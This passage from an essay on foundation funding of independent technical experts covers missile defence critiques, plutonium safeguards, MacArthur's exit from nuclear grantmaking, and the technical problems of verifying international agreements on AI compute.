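By October 2000 Clinton had announced that he would not authorise deployment, as Gronlund (2000), who had co-written the report, told a seminar in China in *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*. The report may have influenced his decision, but the missed intercept in January had given him a reason unrelated to balloon decoys.

The decision did not last. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences, in order to build a limited one against states such as North Korea (Trachtenberg, 2025, *Defending America*). The ground-based system became active in 2004. It now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California (Atlantic Council, *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*), so a single missile with 50 balloons would present more targets than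 the system has interceptors.

Later reviews have mostly repeated the technical doubt, but not always the recommendation. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, acknowledged that decoys could foil the system but still wanted to expand it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists complained at the time. In 2022 a study for the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, concluded that American defences could not be relied on against even a limited strike and probably would not become reliable within 15 years, according to *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas, 2022). The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed this, according to *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (Breaking Defense, 2022).

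Supporters of missile defence also argue that a system can be useful without stopping every warhead. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* holds that missile defence strengthens deterrence and gives leaders time and options in a crisis. An attacker who is unsure whether a missile will get through may well hesitate. The claim about time and options is weaker, because a president who overestimates the defence could take risks in a crisis that a president without one would avoid.

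A lack of public data makes Golden Dome, the current plan, hard for outsiders to assess. President Trump ordered the system in January 2025, with interceptors in orbit as well as on the ground. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while the Pentagon says $185 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, replied that the budget office "is not estimating what I'm building". He may be right. According to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*, the office had to price a notional design because the Pentagon has released few details of the real one. Unlike the critics of 2000, who had a settled design to analyse, outsiders now can always be told that they have analysed the wrong system.

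Foundations still pay for this work. The New-Land Foundation, one of the seven funders in 2000, paid for Lair, Lewis and Stein's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a study of the proposed space-based interceptors.

### Eighty kilograms of plutonium

President Bush announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership in January 2006. Under this plan the United States would resume reprocessing used reactor fuel and burn the recovered plutonium in a new type of reactor. The Department of Energy (2006) promised that this would greatly reduce the waste to be permanently buried at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and indefinitely postpone the need for a second repository. It asked Congress for $250 million for the first year.

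One objection concerns how reprocessing plants account for their plutonium. The plants dissolve fuel in acid, so the plutonium is in solution in tanks and pipes, where nobody can count it piece by piece. Operators instead measure volumes and concentrations. They add what came in to what was there at the start, subtract what went out and what remains, and call any difference "material unaccounted for". There is always some difference because no measurement is exact.

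If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, its annual balance is uncertain by 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms as enough for a weapon. Enough plutonium for ten weapons could therefore be missing without the discrepancy exceeding the measurement error.

The problem gets worse when inspectors have to decide whether to raise the alarm. Suppose the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, and the inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in one out of every twenty years in which nothing is stolen. They must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms (1.65 × 80), and they would catch a theft of that amount only half the time. They could be 95 per cent sure of catching a theft only if it were at least about 264 kilograms, or 33 weapons' worth.

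Balancing the accounts more often helps. A monthly balance covers 667 kilograms, so a 1 per cent error is less than 7 kilograms. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel and add up to about 23 kilograms over the year. But if they come from one badly calibrated instrument, they are all in the same direction and add up to 80 kilograms again.

Supporters of the plan replied that plants also have guards, cameras and seals, which do not depend on weighing the material. The Senate's appropriators pointed out that the proposed process would never separate pure plutonium, and they added money for research on better safeguards. The United States also already has thousands of warheads and no need to divert plutonium from its own plant. The bookkeeping objection applies mainly to theft by insiders and to other countries that might follow the American example and build their own plants.

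### Who cut the budget?

The Princeton program developed a technical critique of the partnership with other MacArthur-funded experts at the Council on Foreign Relations and George Mason University. They worked with a coalition of advocacy groups that included the Federation of American Scientists and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The MacArthur Foundation's reviewers credited this alliance with cutting the proposed 2007 appropriation by about a third. They reported that congressional staff and advocates agreed the cut would have been impossible without the experts' analysis and personal involvement.

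*Nuclear Energy Policy*, Holt's report for Congress, confirms the size of the cut. It puts 2007 funding for the fuel cycle programme that contained the partnership at $167.5 million, 33 per cent below the $250 million request. The cause is less certain, because the advocates were describing their own success and staff who had worked with the experts had good reason to speak well of them. One of the two reviewers taught at George Mason.

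The House committee that made the first cut also published its reasons, and it did not stress plutonium accounting. The American Institute of Physics' *House Appropriations Committee Report Language* (2006) reproduces them at length. The committee cut $96 million from the request but said it "strongly endorses the concept of recycling spent nuclear fuel". It complained that the department had supplied no credible estimate of lifetime costs, had neglected interim storage and seemed to be putting Yucca Mountain "on the back burner". It also noted that the estimated cost of another waste plant, at Hanford, had risen from $4.3 billion to more than $11 billion in three years. A fiscally cautious committee could have reached all of these conclusions without advice from Princeton physicists.

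The Senate's appropriators had access to the same critique. They nonetheless recommended $279 million for the fuel cycle programme, $36 million more than the administration wanted, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Senate Bill Boosts Administration Request for Nuclear Energy Programs* (2006). Most likely, the scientists gave a sceptical House committee better arguments and more confidence, without persuading it that reprocessing was a mistake.

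Firmer evidence of their influence came a year later, when the House committee said the plan "continues to raise concerns among scientists" and had weak support from industry, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *GNEP funding blow*. For 2008 Congress provided $179 million, less than half of the $395 million requested but slightly more than the year before. In June 2008 the House committee voted to give the partnership nothing, as World Nuclear News' *Yucca funded, GNEP 'zeroed'* (2008) reported. When a grantee claims to have "cut" a programme, a funder should therefore ask whether spending fell or only grew more slowly than the administration had requested.

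### The replacement warhead

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was a proposal to replace ageing weapons with a new design that the laboratories could vouch for without a nuclear test. Outsiders could not examine this claim the way they had examined the balloons, because most of the important facts about a warhead are secret. The AAAS task force therefore relied more on the standing of its members than on a calculation that any reader could repeat.

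According to MacArthur's reviewers, the House Appropriations subcommittee cited the task force's report in its own report. This is better evidence than the interviews about reprocessing because anyone can check a citation, but it shows only that members found the task force's report useful. Congress gave the Energy Department no money for the warhead in 2008, but the subcommittee may already have opposed the warhead and used the report to justify refusing the money.

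A group that campaigned against new warheads would have struggled to convince anyone that it had weighed secret evidence fairly. But even with a neutral body, readers had to take more on trust, because they could not check the task force's work as Rubin had checked the balloon calculations.

### Is it advocacy?

Critics have several grounds for objecting to this work. *Countermeasures* opens by urging the United States to shelve its plans as "unworkable and counterproductive", before presenting any calculations. Two of its thirteen chapters deal with diplomacy and the reactions of Russia and China, on which the physicists and engineers who wrote it had no special authority. Its publisher was campaigning against the system, and several of its funders had supported arms control work for years.

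Rubin challenged the weakest point in the argument by asking why Russia or China would build more missiles in response to a useless defence. Dietz and colleagues replied that foreign scientists would understand the system's flaws, but their political leaders would not believe that the United States had spent billions on something that didn't work. This reply is plausible, but it is a guess about politics, and a reader can accept the physics of the balloons without accepting it. China later had other reasons to expand its arsenal as well.

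None of this makes the calculations wrong. Rubin had a strong motive to find an error in them and reported none. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a later study for the American Physical Society, reached similar conclusions with a more mixed group, which included scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories as well as the Union of Concerned Scientists. The two studies are not wholly separate, because the field is small and the same few people often work on such studies. Steve Fetter, who had helped to measure the warhead on the *Slava* in 1989, took part in both.

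Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, has nearly the opposite complaint, that such scientists were too close to the government. In *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), an interview about his book *Strange Stability*, he says that the leading arms control scientists of the Cold War represented weapons contractors and other military institutions, whose interests shaped their advice. He says they always wanted more research on better weapons and dismissed disarmament as utopian because nobody could verify it. Matias's essay on the book, also titled *Strange Stability* (2026), highlights Wilson's name for this outlook, the "doctrine of development without deployment".

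The phrase describes parts of the record uncomfortably well. Sessler and colleagues advised the government to postpone deployment and test the system more rigorously, which would have kept the engineers employed. The replacement warhead debate was about which warheads to keep. Critics of reprocessing persuaded a committee to approve a smaller budget, but the committee still wanted reprocessing. Some of the people overlap too. Richard Garwin, one of Sessler's co-authors in 2000, had written about missile defence with Hans Bethe in 1968, and both Garwin and Bethe had worked for the weapons laboratories.

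But Wilson's argument is about government advisers, and foundations began paying for independent experts partly so that they would not depend on government. The physicists who signed the pledge against Reagan's programme refused to do the research, and the Princeton group has spent decades on the verification of disarmament that Wilson's advisers called impossible. His criticism is most useful to funders as a warning about which questions get asked. An expert who wants a hearing from a budget committee has to discuss next year's budget, and will tend to propose changes the committee could adopt. If every grantee does this, none of them will ask whether the weapon should exist.

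### What a funder can look for

An analyst's assumptions are a better guide to their honesty than their conclusions. Sessler and colleagues assumed that every component of the missile defence would work and still found that the system would fail, which made their result hard to dismiss. A critique that depends on delays, overruns and broken parts is weaker, even if all of those are likely.

A study should also state what result would change its conclusions. The test with unannounced decoys was a good example, although the report might have been more convincing if it had withheld its verdict until someone ran the test. A funder can also pay for hostile review. Rubin's critique arrived three months after publication, nobody published it, and its target got a copy only through a third party. For a modest fee, an engineer of his experience could have reviewed the draft, and the report could have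 included the objections and replies.

Physicists can express political opinions about a programme they study, but it helps to publish them separately from the technical analysis. After the American Physical Society's study, the study's chair and one of its co-chairs argued against the current programme in a separate article, Lamb and Grego's *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). Readers who reject that article can still use the study. Funders can also separate analysis from campaigning by giving each its own grant, so that the analysts are paid whether or not the campaigners like their findings.

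A group's long record of finding fault is hard to interpret, because outside critics choose programmes they expect to be flawed. Findings that a group's allies would rather not hear are more informative, such as Cochran's conclusion that his detectors would probably miss a shielded warhead. Before renewing a grant, a funder could ask the group to list the official claims it has checked and found correct.

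## Judging the results and ending the support

A foundation can check what a group got right before renewing its grant. Deciding whether to keep funding a whole field is harder, and foundations seldom explain such decisions in detail. MacArthur's exit from nuclear work is unusually well documented because the foundation had set a goal with a deadline, hired outside evaluators to measure progress and published their report.

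### The goal

Julia Stasch inherited 18 programmes when she became MacArthur's president in 2014, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. She shifted much of the money into a few Big Bets. The board endorsed the nuclear one in December 2015. Its goal was to stop producing fissile material worldwide and eliminate existing stocks, although governments had not yet agreed even to ban new production for weapons.

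Accounts of the deadline differ. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* gives 2025 for the whole goal. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), which MacArthur commissioned from the consultancy ORS Impact, gives two dates. By 2025, the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, national policies and habits of restraint that limit nuclear weapons, should be stable. By 2030, governments should have negotiated an agreement to end production and eliminate stocks. The evaluators worked with the foundation's own plan, so their dates are probably right.

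MacArthur expected its grants to work in stages. Experts would develop proposals, brief officials and keep unofficial talks going between rival countries. This would help steady the regime, which would then make the agreement possible. By June 2020 the foundation had made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. The Arms Control Association's slightly later count is $104 million to 87 organisations. After Donald Trump's election in 2016 the board put more of the money into protecting existing treaties, but largely kept the plan's methods and expected results.

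### How the evaluators measured progress

ORS Impact started work in November 2017, but it gathered the evidence for its report between May 2019 and June 2020, after the board had approved the final plan and the framework for evaluating it. By then most of the bet's first four years had passed. Several grantees told the evaluators they knew little about the strategy or its goal when they received their grants. MacArthur explained its plan to them at meetings in September and October 2019.

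The evaluators interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, and read grant reports. They also commissioned a study of what members of Congress said about nuclear weapons and a scorecard of their legislative record. They classed the gains they found as "palliative" if they slowed a decline, "stabilizing" if they kept conditions from worsening, and "transformative" if they improved conditions. They then asked whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the goal, meaning a clear likelihood of reaching it.

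This method can show that officials used an expert's work, but it is poor at showing what would have happened without the expert. MacArthur had paid for 18 fellows to work in Congress, and senators who had hosted one introduced 13 of the 15 Senate nuclear bills in the session then under way. But senators who already care about nuclear policy are more likely to want a fellow, and might have introduced the bills anyway. The evaluators made the same point about a similar pattern in the House.

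### What they found

Grantees had contributed to at least four national decisions. The largest concerned a plant in South Carolina that was supposed to turn 17 tons of surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Under successive presidents, several groups had argued that the plant was dangerous and that the government could dispose of the plutonium in other ways. In 2017 Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction, and the project closed in 2018. By 2014, however, its projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which would have worried Congress even without the groups' arguments. Still, interviews with officials supported the grantees' claim to have shaped the debate.

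The other decisions were smaller. Congress began funding research on submarine reactors that could run on low-enriched uranium, although naval officials resisted the idea. It provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. In Finland, a grantee helped the nuclear regulator develop tamper-proof records for buried reactor fuel.

The third was in Japan, where a grantee noticed in 2015 that the country's 1988 nuclear agreement with the United States would soon be open to renegotiation. In 2018 the Japanese government publicly accepted for the first time that it needed to reduce its plutonium stock, and its atomic energy commission adopted some of the grantee's recommendations. This may be the best evidence of the four, because former American officials confirmed the grantee's influence and the project had no runaway costs that could explain the result instead.

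Progress towards the goal was slight. Gienapp and colleagues report that the world's stock of highly enriched uranium fell from about 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 tonnes in 2019, a change smaller than the 130-tonne uncertainty in the later figure. At that rate, eliminating the stock would take about 95 years. The stock of plutonium rose from about 505 to 520 tonnes. The 2015 figures came from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which MacArthur had helped to found, so MacArthur had paid for a way to see that its own programme was falling short.

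The regime had weakened too. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty allowing observation flights over military sites. No new country had acquired nuclear weapons and the number of weapons worldwide had not risen much, but the evaluators could not link either fact to the grants. They concluded that there was no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement by 2030.

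Two other findings matter more to a funder planning a similar programme. The evaluators noted that progress towards a negotiated agreement had "not been a primary focus of grant investments", so MacArthur was judging the programme by a goal that most of its grants did not directly pursue. They also found that grantees could make good use of opportunities when governments were already weighing a decision, but could rarely create those opportunities.

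### A verdict on the bet or on the field?

At the end of 2020, MacArthur decided to stop making nuclear grants. It told grantees by email in February 2021 and set aside $30 million for three years of closing grants, which it called a capstone.

The foundation's defence is that it had promised to judge the bet by its goal. Valerie Chang, who ran the nuclear programme, told Inside Philanthropy for *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that neither the foundation's investments nor outside conditions offered a clear path to that goal. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch in 2019, argues that a foundation has to end programmes to change with the times and support different grantees. He is right that the money had other uses, and a foundation has little reason to commission evaluations if it never acts on unfavourable results.

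The board left the whole nuclear field, even though the evaluators had tested only one strategy. The MacArthur Foundation warned in its own summary that applying the findings to grantees' work in general, or to the wider nuclear field, would be "a misuse of this report". The Arms Control Association asked why the board had not chosen a more achievable nuclear goal. The evaluators seem to have expected the board to do something like that, since they recommended adding public campaigns to the work with officials, reducing duplication among grantees, and studying the risks of new types of reactor.

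The MacArthur Foundation says the evaluation was only one of several things the board considered. Stasch had already left, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares. A programme is easier to close once its main sponsors have left, whatever its evaluators conclude.

Grantees mostly objected to the measure. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that people had been working on fissile material since the 1960s and that it could be unrealistic to expect a transformation in five or ten years. Krepon, who had spent his career at the Stimson Center, a Washington institute that MacArthur supported, goes further in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. He argues that big problems need managing because they "resist eradication". In his view, success in this field includes what does not happen, such as a nuclear test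 or the theft of a bomb.

This amounts to treating expertise as insurance, and the comparison works up to a point. A homeowner whose house has not burned down hasn't wasted the premium. But Krepon also writes that every annual bet MacArthur placed on preventing nuclear war "was a success", and by that reasoning no year without a nuclear war could count against a grant. A funder also couldn't tell whether half the money would have bought the same protection.

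Ward Wilson, who runs a small disarmament group in the Chicago area, thought the cautious, step-by-step approach had failed. In *Why nuclear arms control is dead*, published in The Hill, he argues that arms control experts accepted their opponents' claim that nuclear weapons are the ultimate guarantee of safety, then worked on modest limits instead of challenging it. As evidence he cites China's new missile silos and seven foundations that had "evidently" lost faith in the step-by-step approach.

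Wilson's list is weak evidence. It includes the John Merck Fund, which had left the field to concentrate on the environment, and the Skoll Foundation, which told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 that it was still funding nuclear work and had no plans to change. The silos are evidence against any claim that arms control was restraining China, but they don't show that bolder campaigners would have done better. Wilson's more useful point is that an expert who only improves existing policy may never test the assumptions behind it. Some of MacArthur's closing grants later tried to test those assumptions.

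### The same grants, judged twice

| Work MacArthur supported | Judged by the goal | Judged by the capacity kept |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the South Carolina plant | Minor gain: the plutonium still exists | Good: the analysis was ready when Congress lost patience |
| Advice on Japan's plutonium | Minor gain: a promise to reduce one stock | Good: a grantee saw the date coming and had proposals |
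| Proposals for a ban on producing fissile material | Failure: no formal negotiations | Fair: a draft exists, with people who can explain it |
| Unofficial talks with Russians, Iranians and North Koreans | Failure: official relations got worse | Fair: contacts survived, but they need upkeep |

The programme was failing to meet its goal, and more years of the same grants would probably not have changed that. Judged by capacity, however, it was doing roughly what independent experts can do, and neither column alone is the true verdict.

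A short deadline is particularly unsuitable for work that depends on openings. Suppose useful openings on a subject come at random, with a one in ten chance each year. The chance of getting none in five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so a funder that reviewed a competent group after five years would more often than not see no results from its money. If the funder supported groups on four unrelated subjects, the chance that all four would have no openings would be only about 12 per cent (0.59⁴). Nuclear subjects are related, though, because one hostile administration or war can close several openings at once, as happened after 2016.

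Opportunities for progress are also hard to predict. In 2020 the evaluators thought New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was unlikely to be renewed. The two governments extended it early the next year, around the time MacArthur was telling grantees that it would leave the field.

A funder that judges its grants by the capacity they maintain still needs a test that those grants could fail. It could count the people able to do a particular calculation and find out how many of them are near retirement. It could also check whether officials call them, or give the group an unannounced question and see how good its answer is after a week. The evaluators' complaint about duplication also applies, because if two groups would give a committee the same answer, the funder may need only one of them as insurance.

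### How much money left

MacArthur provided about 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for non-governmental nuclear work, according to a widely repeated estimate attributed to the foundation itself. Toma's figures, from the Peace and Security Funders Group, imply about 32 per cent ($15 million of $47 million a year). The choice of years may explain much of the difference. Her $15 million is an average for 2014 to 2020, whereas Inside Philanthropy put MacArthur's grants during the Big Bet at around $20 million a year, which would be 43 per cent of the same total.

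In 2022 Toma forecast that the annual total would fall only to about $42 million after 2023, because a newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, expected to give around $10 million a year. That forecast appears to be the latest figure based on the group's data, with no published total yet to check it against. The data also arrive slowly, rely on what funders choose to report and leave out anonymous donors.

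Total funding can hold steady while particular groups lose theirs. Toma found that several of MacArthur's grantees had few other major funders. Some groups may similarly have lost funding in 2001, when W. Alton Jones and the John Merck Fund left the field just as the much larger Nuclear Threat Initiative was starting. Merck's disarmament grants had averaged about $34,000, and a large new organisation does not necessarily support groups that depend on grants of that size.

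The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) is the best account of what happened to the grantees, though MacArthur published it about its own grantmaking. It draws on 62 interviews, roughly half of them with people outside the funded organisations. Ten long-established groups had shared $12.8 million of flexible money, about half of the closing grants the evaluators examined. Nearly half of the ten had found "some form or amount" of replacement funding by the end, a description that would cover even a small sum. Most were anxious but hopeful, a couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis, and a couple were confident.

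The foundation gave another $5.5 million to thirteen organisations to bring new people into the field, especially women, people of colour and young people. A few grantees reported that the women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Recruiting people as the field's largest funder leaves may do them little good unless someone has arranged to pay them afterwards. The foundation spent smaller sums on alternatives to deterrence theory ($4.3 million) and on the security risks of expanding nuclear power ($3.1 million).

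According to Inside Philanthropy, the funders still active by early 2024 included Skoll and Ploughshares, and Ploughshares hoped to fill part of the gap MacArthur had left. Carnegie remains the most visible funder in 2026, but it was already one of the largest before MacArthur left, so it fills the gap only if it is giving more than it used to.

### Princeton after MacArthur

In 2022 MacArthur made its last grant to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, partly to give the group more time. The $1 million equaled roughly fifteen months of the foundation's usual support.

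Carnegie has since kept funding the program. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Princeton University* lists a series of grants to the program since December 2017, each starting by the time the previous one was due to end. Until 2021 the grants' stated purposes were research, training and work with policy-makers. The June 2024 grant was the first in the series that Carnegie called core support. It is probably the one announced in Princeton University's *Carnegie Corporation Awards Science and Global Security Program a $750,000 Grant*.

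Carnegie made another 24-month core grant in December 2025, six months before the earlier one was due to end. The new grant is probably worth $800,000, which would raise Carnegie's core support from $375,000 to $400,000 a year, still only half of MacArthur's average. In September 2025, Carnegie also gave the program a separate two-year grant to assess whether new sensors, artificial intelligence and missile defences could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy.

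The program has therefore survived MacArthur's exit, and the change to core support came when it was most useful. According to Princeton University, the program's work includes a journal, a summer school, the fissile materials panel and verification experiments with a national plasma physics laboratory, which is a lot for $375,000 a year to support. Two-year grants are also short for training scientists. A doctoral student who takes five years would need at least three grants in a row, all from a foundation that could also decide to leave, as MacArthur did.

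### How to leave

MacArthur gave its grantees nearly three years' notice, and several thanked it for that, but the decision still surprised people. John Tierney, who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that he had not expected it and was not sure anyone in the field had, even though Big Bets were supposed to be temporary. MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should have a concrete plan for the end from the start and avoid ambiguity about it. The foundation had ended the programme earlier than it originally intended. An end date in the first grant letter, with a promise of at least three years' warning of any earlier exit, would have left less room for misunderstanding.

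The amount of bridging money should depend on how much each group relies on the funder. The Arms Control Association was getting $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget. Cutting that by $100,000 a year would give it a manageable sum to replace each time, whereas a single large final payment would only delay the date when it had to replace the full $400,000 at once. The money should also be unrestricted. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater describe one grantee that used its last award to obtain matching money from an individual donor, and another that proposed to endow a permanent fellowship. But at a 5 per cent yield, a $1 million endowment pays $50,000 a year, which may not cover one fellow.

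A departing foundation can find other donors better than its grantees can, since they compete with one another for the same few funders. MacArthur approached other foundations about the gaps it was leaving. Inside Philanthropy reports that this had brought new money to fields such as criminal justice and climate, but mentions none for nuclear work. A funder could start these conversations before it announces its exit and share its files on each grantee, with the grantee's permission. If nobody is willing to take over, the board should know that before it votes on the exit.

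The measure of success has to be set before the first grant. The funder and grantee could agree on a policy goal and a separate standard for the group's capacity, with a review date for each. They should also record what would happen after a bad result. Missing the policy goal might end the strategy for reaching it, but the core grants would stop only if the group could no longer do the technical work or officials had stopped using it.

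## What compute verification asks of technical experts

A funder that judges a group by its capacity has to know what the group should be able to do. In nuclear arms control this is fairly settled, and many of the instruments have existed for decades. Experts in compute verification still have to design most of their instruments, for an international agreement that no government has yet signed.

Such an agreement might limit the size of a training run, in which thousands of chips work together for months to produce an AI model. It might instead require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Either way, one state would want to check what another's chips were doing, and the other state would not want to reveal how its models worked.

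### Three tasks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that reported model tests are authentic. It assumes that the cheater is a well-funded, skilled government.

Inspectors could start locating chips at once if the host let them in. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. A chip could also report its position remotely by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds to come back shows that the chip is no further away than

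distance = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away but cannot make it seem nearer. The main risk is that somebody extracts the secret key with which the chip signs its replies and uses it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and many buildings could hold them.

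To rule out a large training run, a verifier would first set aside data centres that could not support one. The operators of the rest would record what their chips did. The verifier would then re-run samples of that work on computers both sides trusted, and check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the data that chips exchange during training.

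To check a reported test, the verifier needs to know that the developer tested the model it actually uses, and neither side should be able to steal the other's secrets. Engineers can work on both problems. But the test also has to measure something that matters, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is too immature to ensure that. They conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of research, although a state willing to admit inspectors could often do without the more advanced ones.

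### Counting the chips for one training run

The size of a training run, measured in arithmetical operations, determines how many chips it needs:

chips = total operations / (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

Suppose an agreement forbids runs of 10^26 operations and a state wants to complete one in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, the state needs

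10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw about 29 megawatts, day and night. The electricity company would notice a load of that size. But somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. An inspector could use power records to decide where to look, but not to determine what the chips were doing.

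The purchase would leave records too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 per H100, which would put the cost of the chips alone at about $870 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of the others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for more than thirty such runs, though they are probably scattered among many owners.

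Network traffic could help show what the chips were doing. A data centre that serves customers sends out a steady stream of answers, while one that is training a model sends out much less because its chips mostly exchange data with one another. An inspector watching the outside connection might notice the difference, unless the operator did both kinds of work in the same building. If the operator divided a training run among several sites, the sites would have to exchange data, and inspectors could look for that.

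All of these signs weaken as training requires less computation. If better methods let a developer get the same abilities from a tenth of the operations, the number of chips, the power and the cost also fall to a tenth.

| Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Power | Cost of chips | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | $8.7 billion | Very good |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | $870 million | Good, unless the owner hides it |
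| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | $87 million | Poor |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.29 MW | $8.7 million | Very poor: it would fit in three shipping containers |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. A large site needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. They cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site of 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel or a hospital. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the example, could go undetected if its owner tried to hide it.

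A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. Ten thousand chips would finish the 10^26 run in 290 days. Or it could split the run across six sites of about 5,000 chips each, with each site drawing only about 5 megawatts. The choice of limit also matters, since proposals for international agreements set their strict limits anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of verification. Tracking new chips from the factory holds up better because it does not depend on the size of the building that houses them. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn against putting most research into the search, where progress may be hardest.

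### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | What it measures | Who must cooperate | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of the programs and data each chip used | Chip designers, manufacturers and the data centre's operator | Early versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |
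| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | The operator, and equipment makers for the strongest version | Design stage |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals | The operator, and both sides to run a trusted computer for analysis | Research stage |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | The host government and employers, who must let staff meet inspectors | Could start soon, reliability unknown |
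| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff tell inspectors | The host government and employers | Could start soon, reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Evidence from informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Nobody on the side under suspicion | In use for other agreements |

Chips with built-in security features would give the most detail, because they could record their own work and sign the record. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. But researchers with small budgets have broken similar features on other processors several times. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. A verifier would also have to trust a chip that its rival might have designed.

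Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem, because both sides can examine a simple device before anyone installs it. But these devices provide only indirect evidence of what the chip is doing, so the result is less precise.

Employees may be the hardest thing to hide. OpenAI's published list of GPT-4 contributors has 287 names, and Google's list for Gemini has 1,254. A government could try to confine a violation to a few loyal people, and that will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. In a related area, the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected when their information exposes illegal chip exports, though it still needed approval from the House of Representatives, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee abroad who reports a government's violation takes a far greater risk, which money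 may not offset.

### A current probe and a gateway

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most encouraging experiment with sensors, though it tested only one chip. A probe clamped around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or processing user requests, then flagged anything different. The program was given no examples of training, but it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

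At that rate, the same monitor on each of 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. An inspector would need a rule for combining the signals before the monitors were of any use. The model in the experiment was far smaller than any leading one, and Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who studied it and adapted. The method also depends on a recording of permitted work, and if the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor may later miss training without giving any sign of trouble.

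Earlier in the year, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate evasion. Kimpson's experiment and two others he describes have begun this testing. The other two identified ordinary training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but the detection rate fell below half against some disguises.

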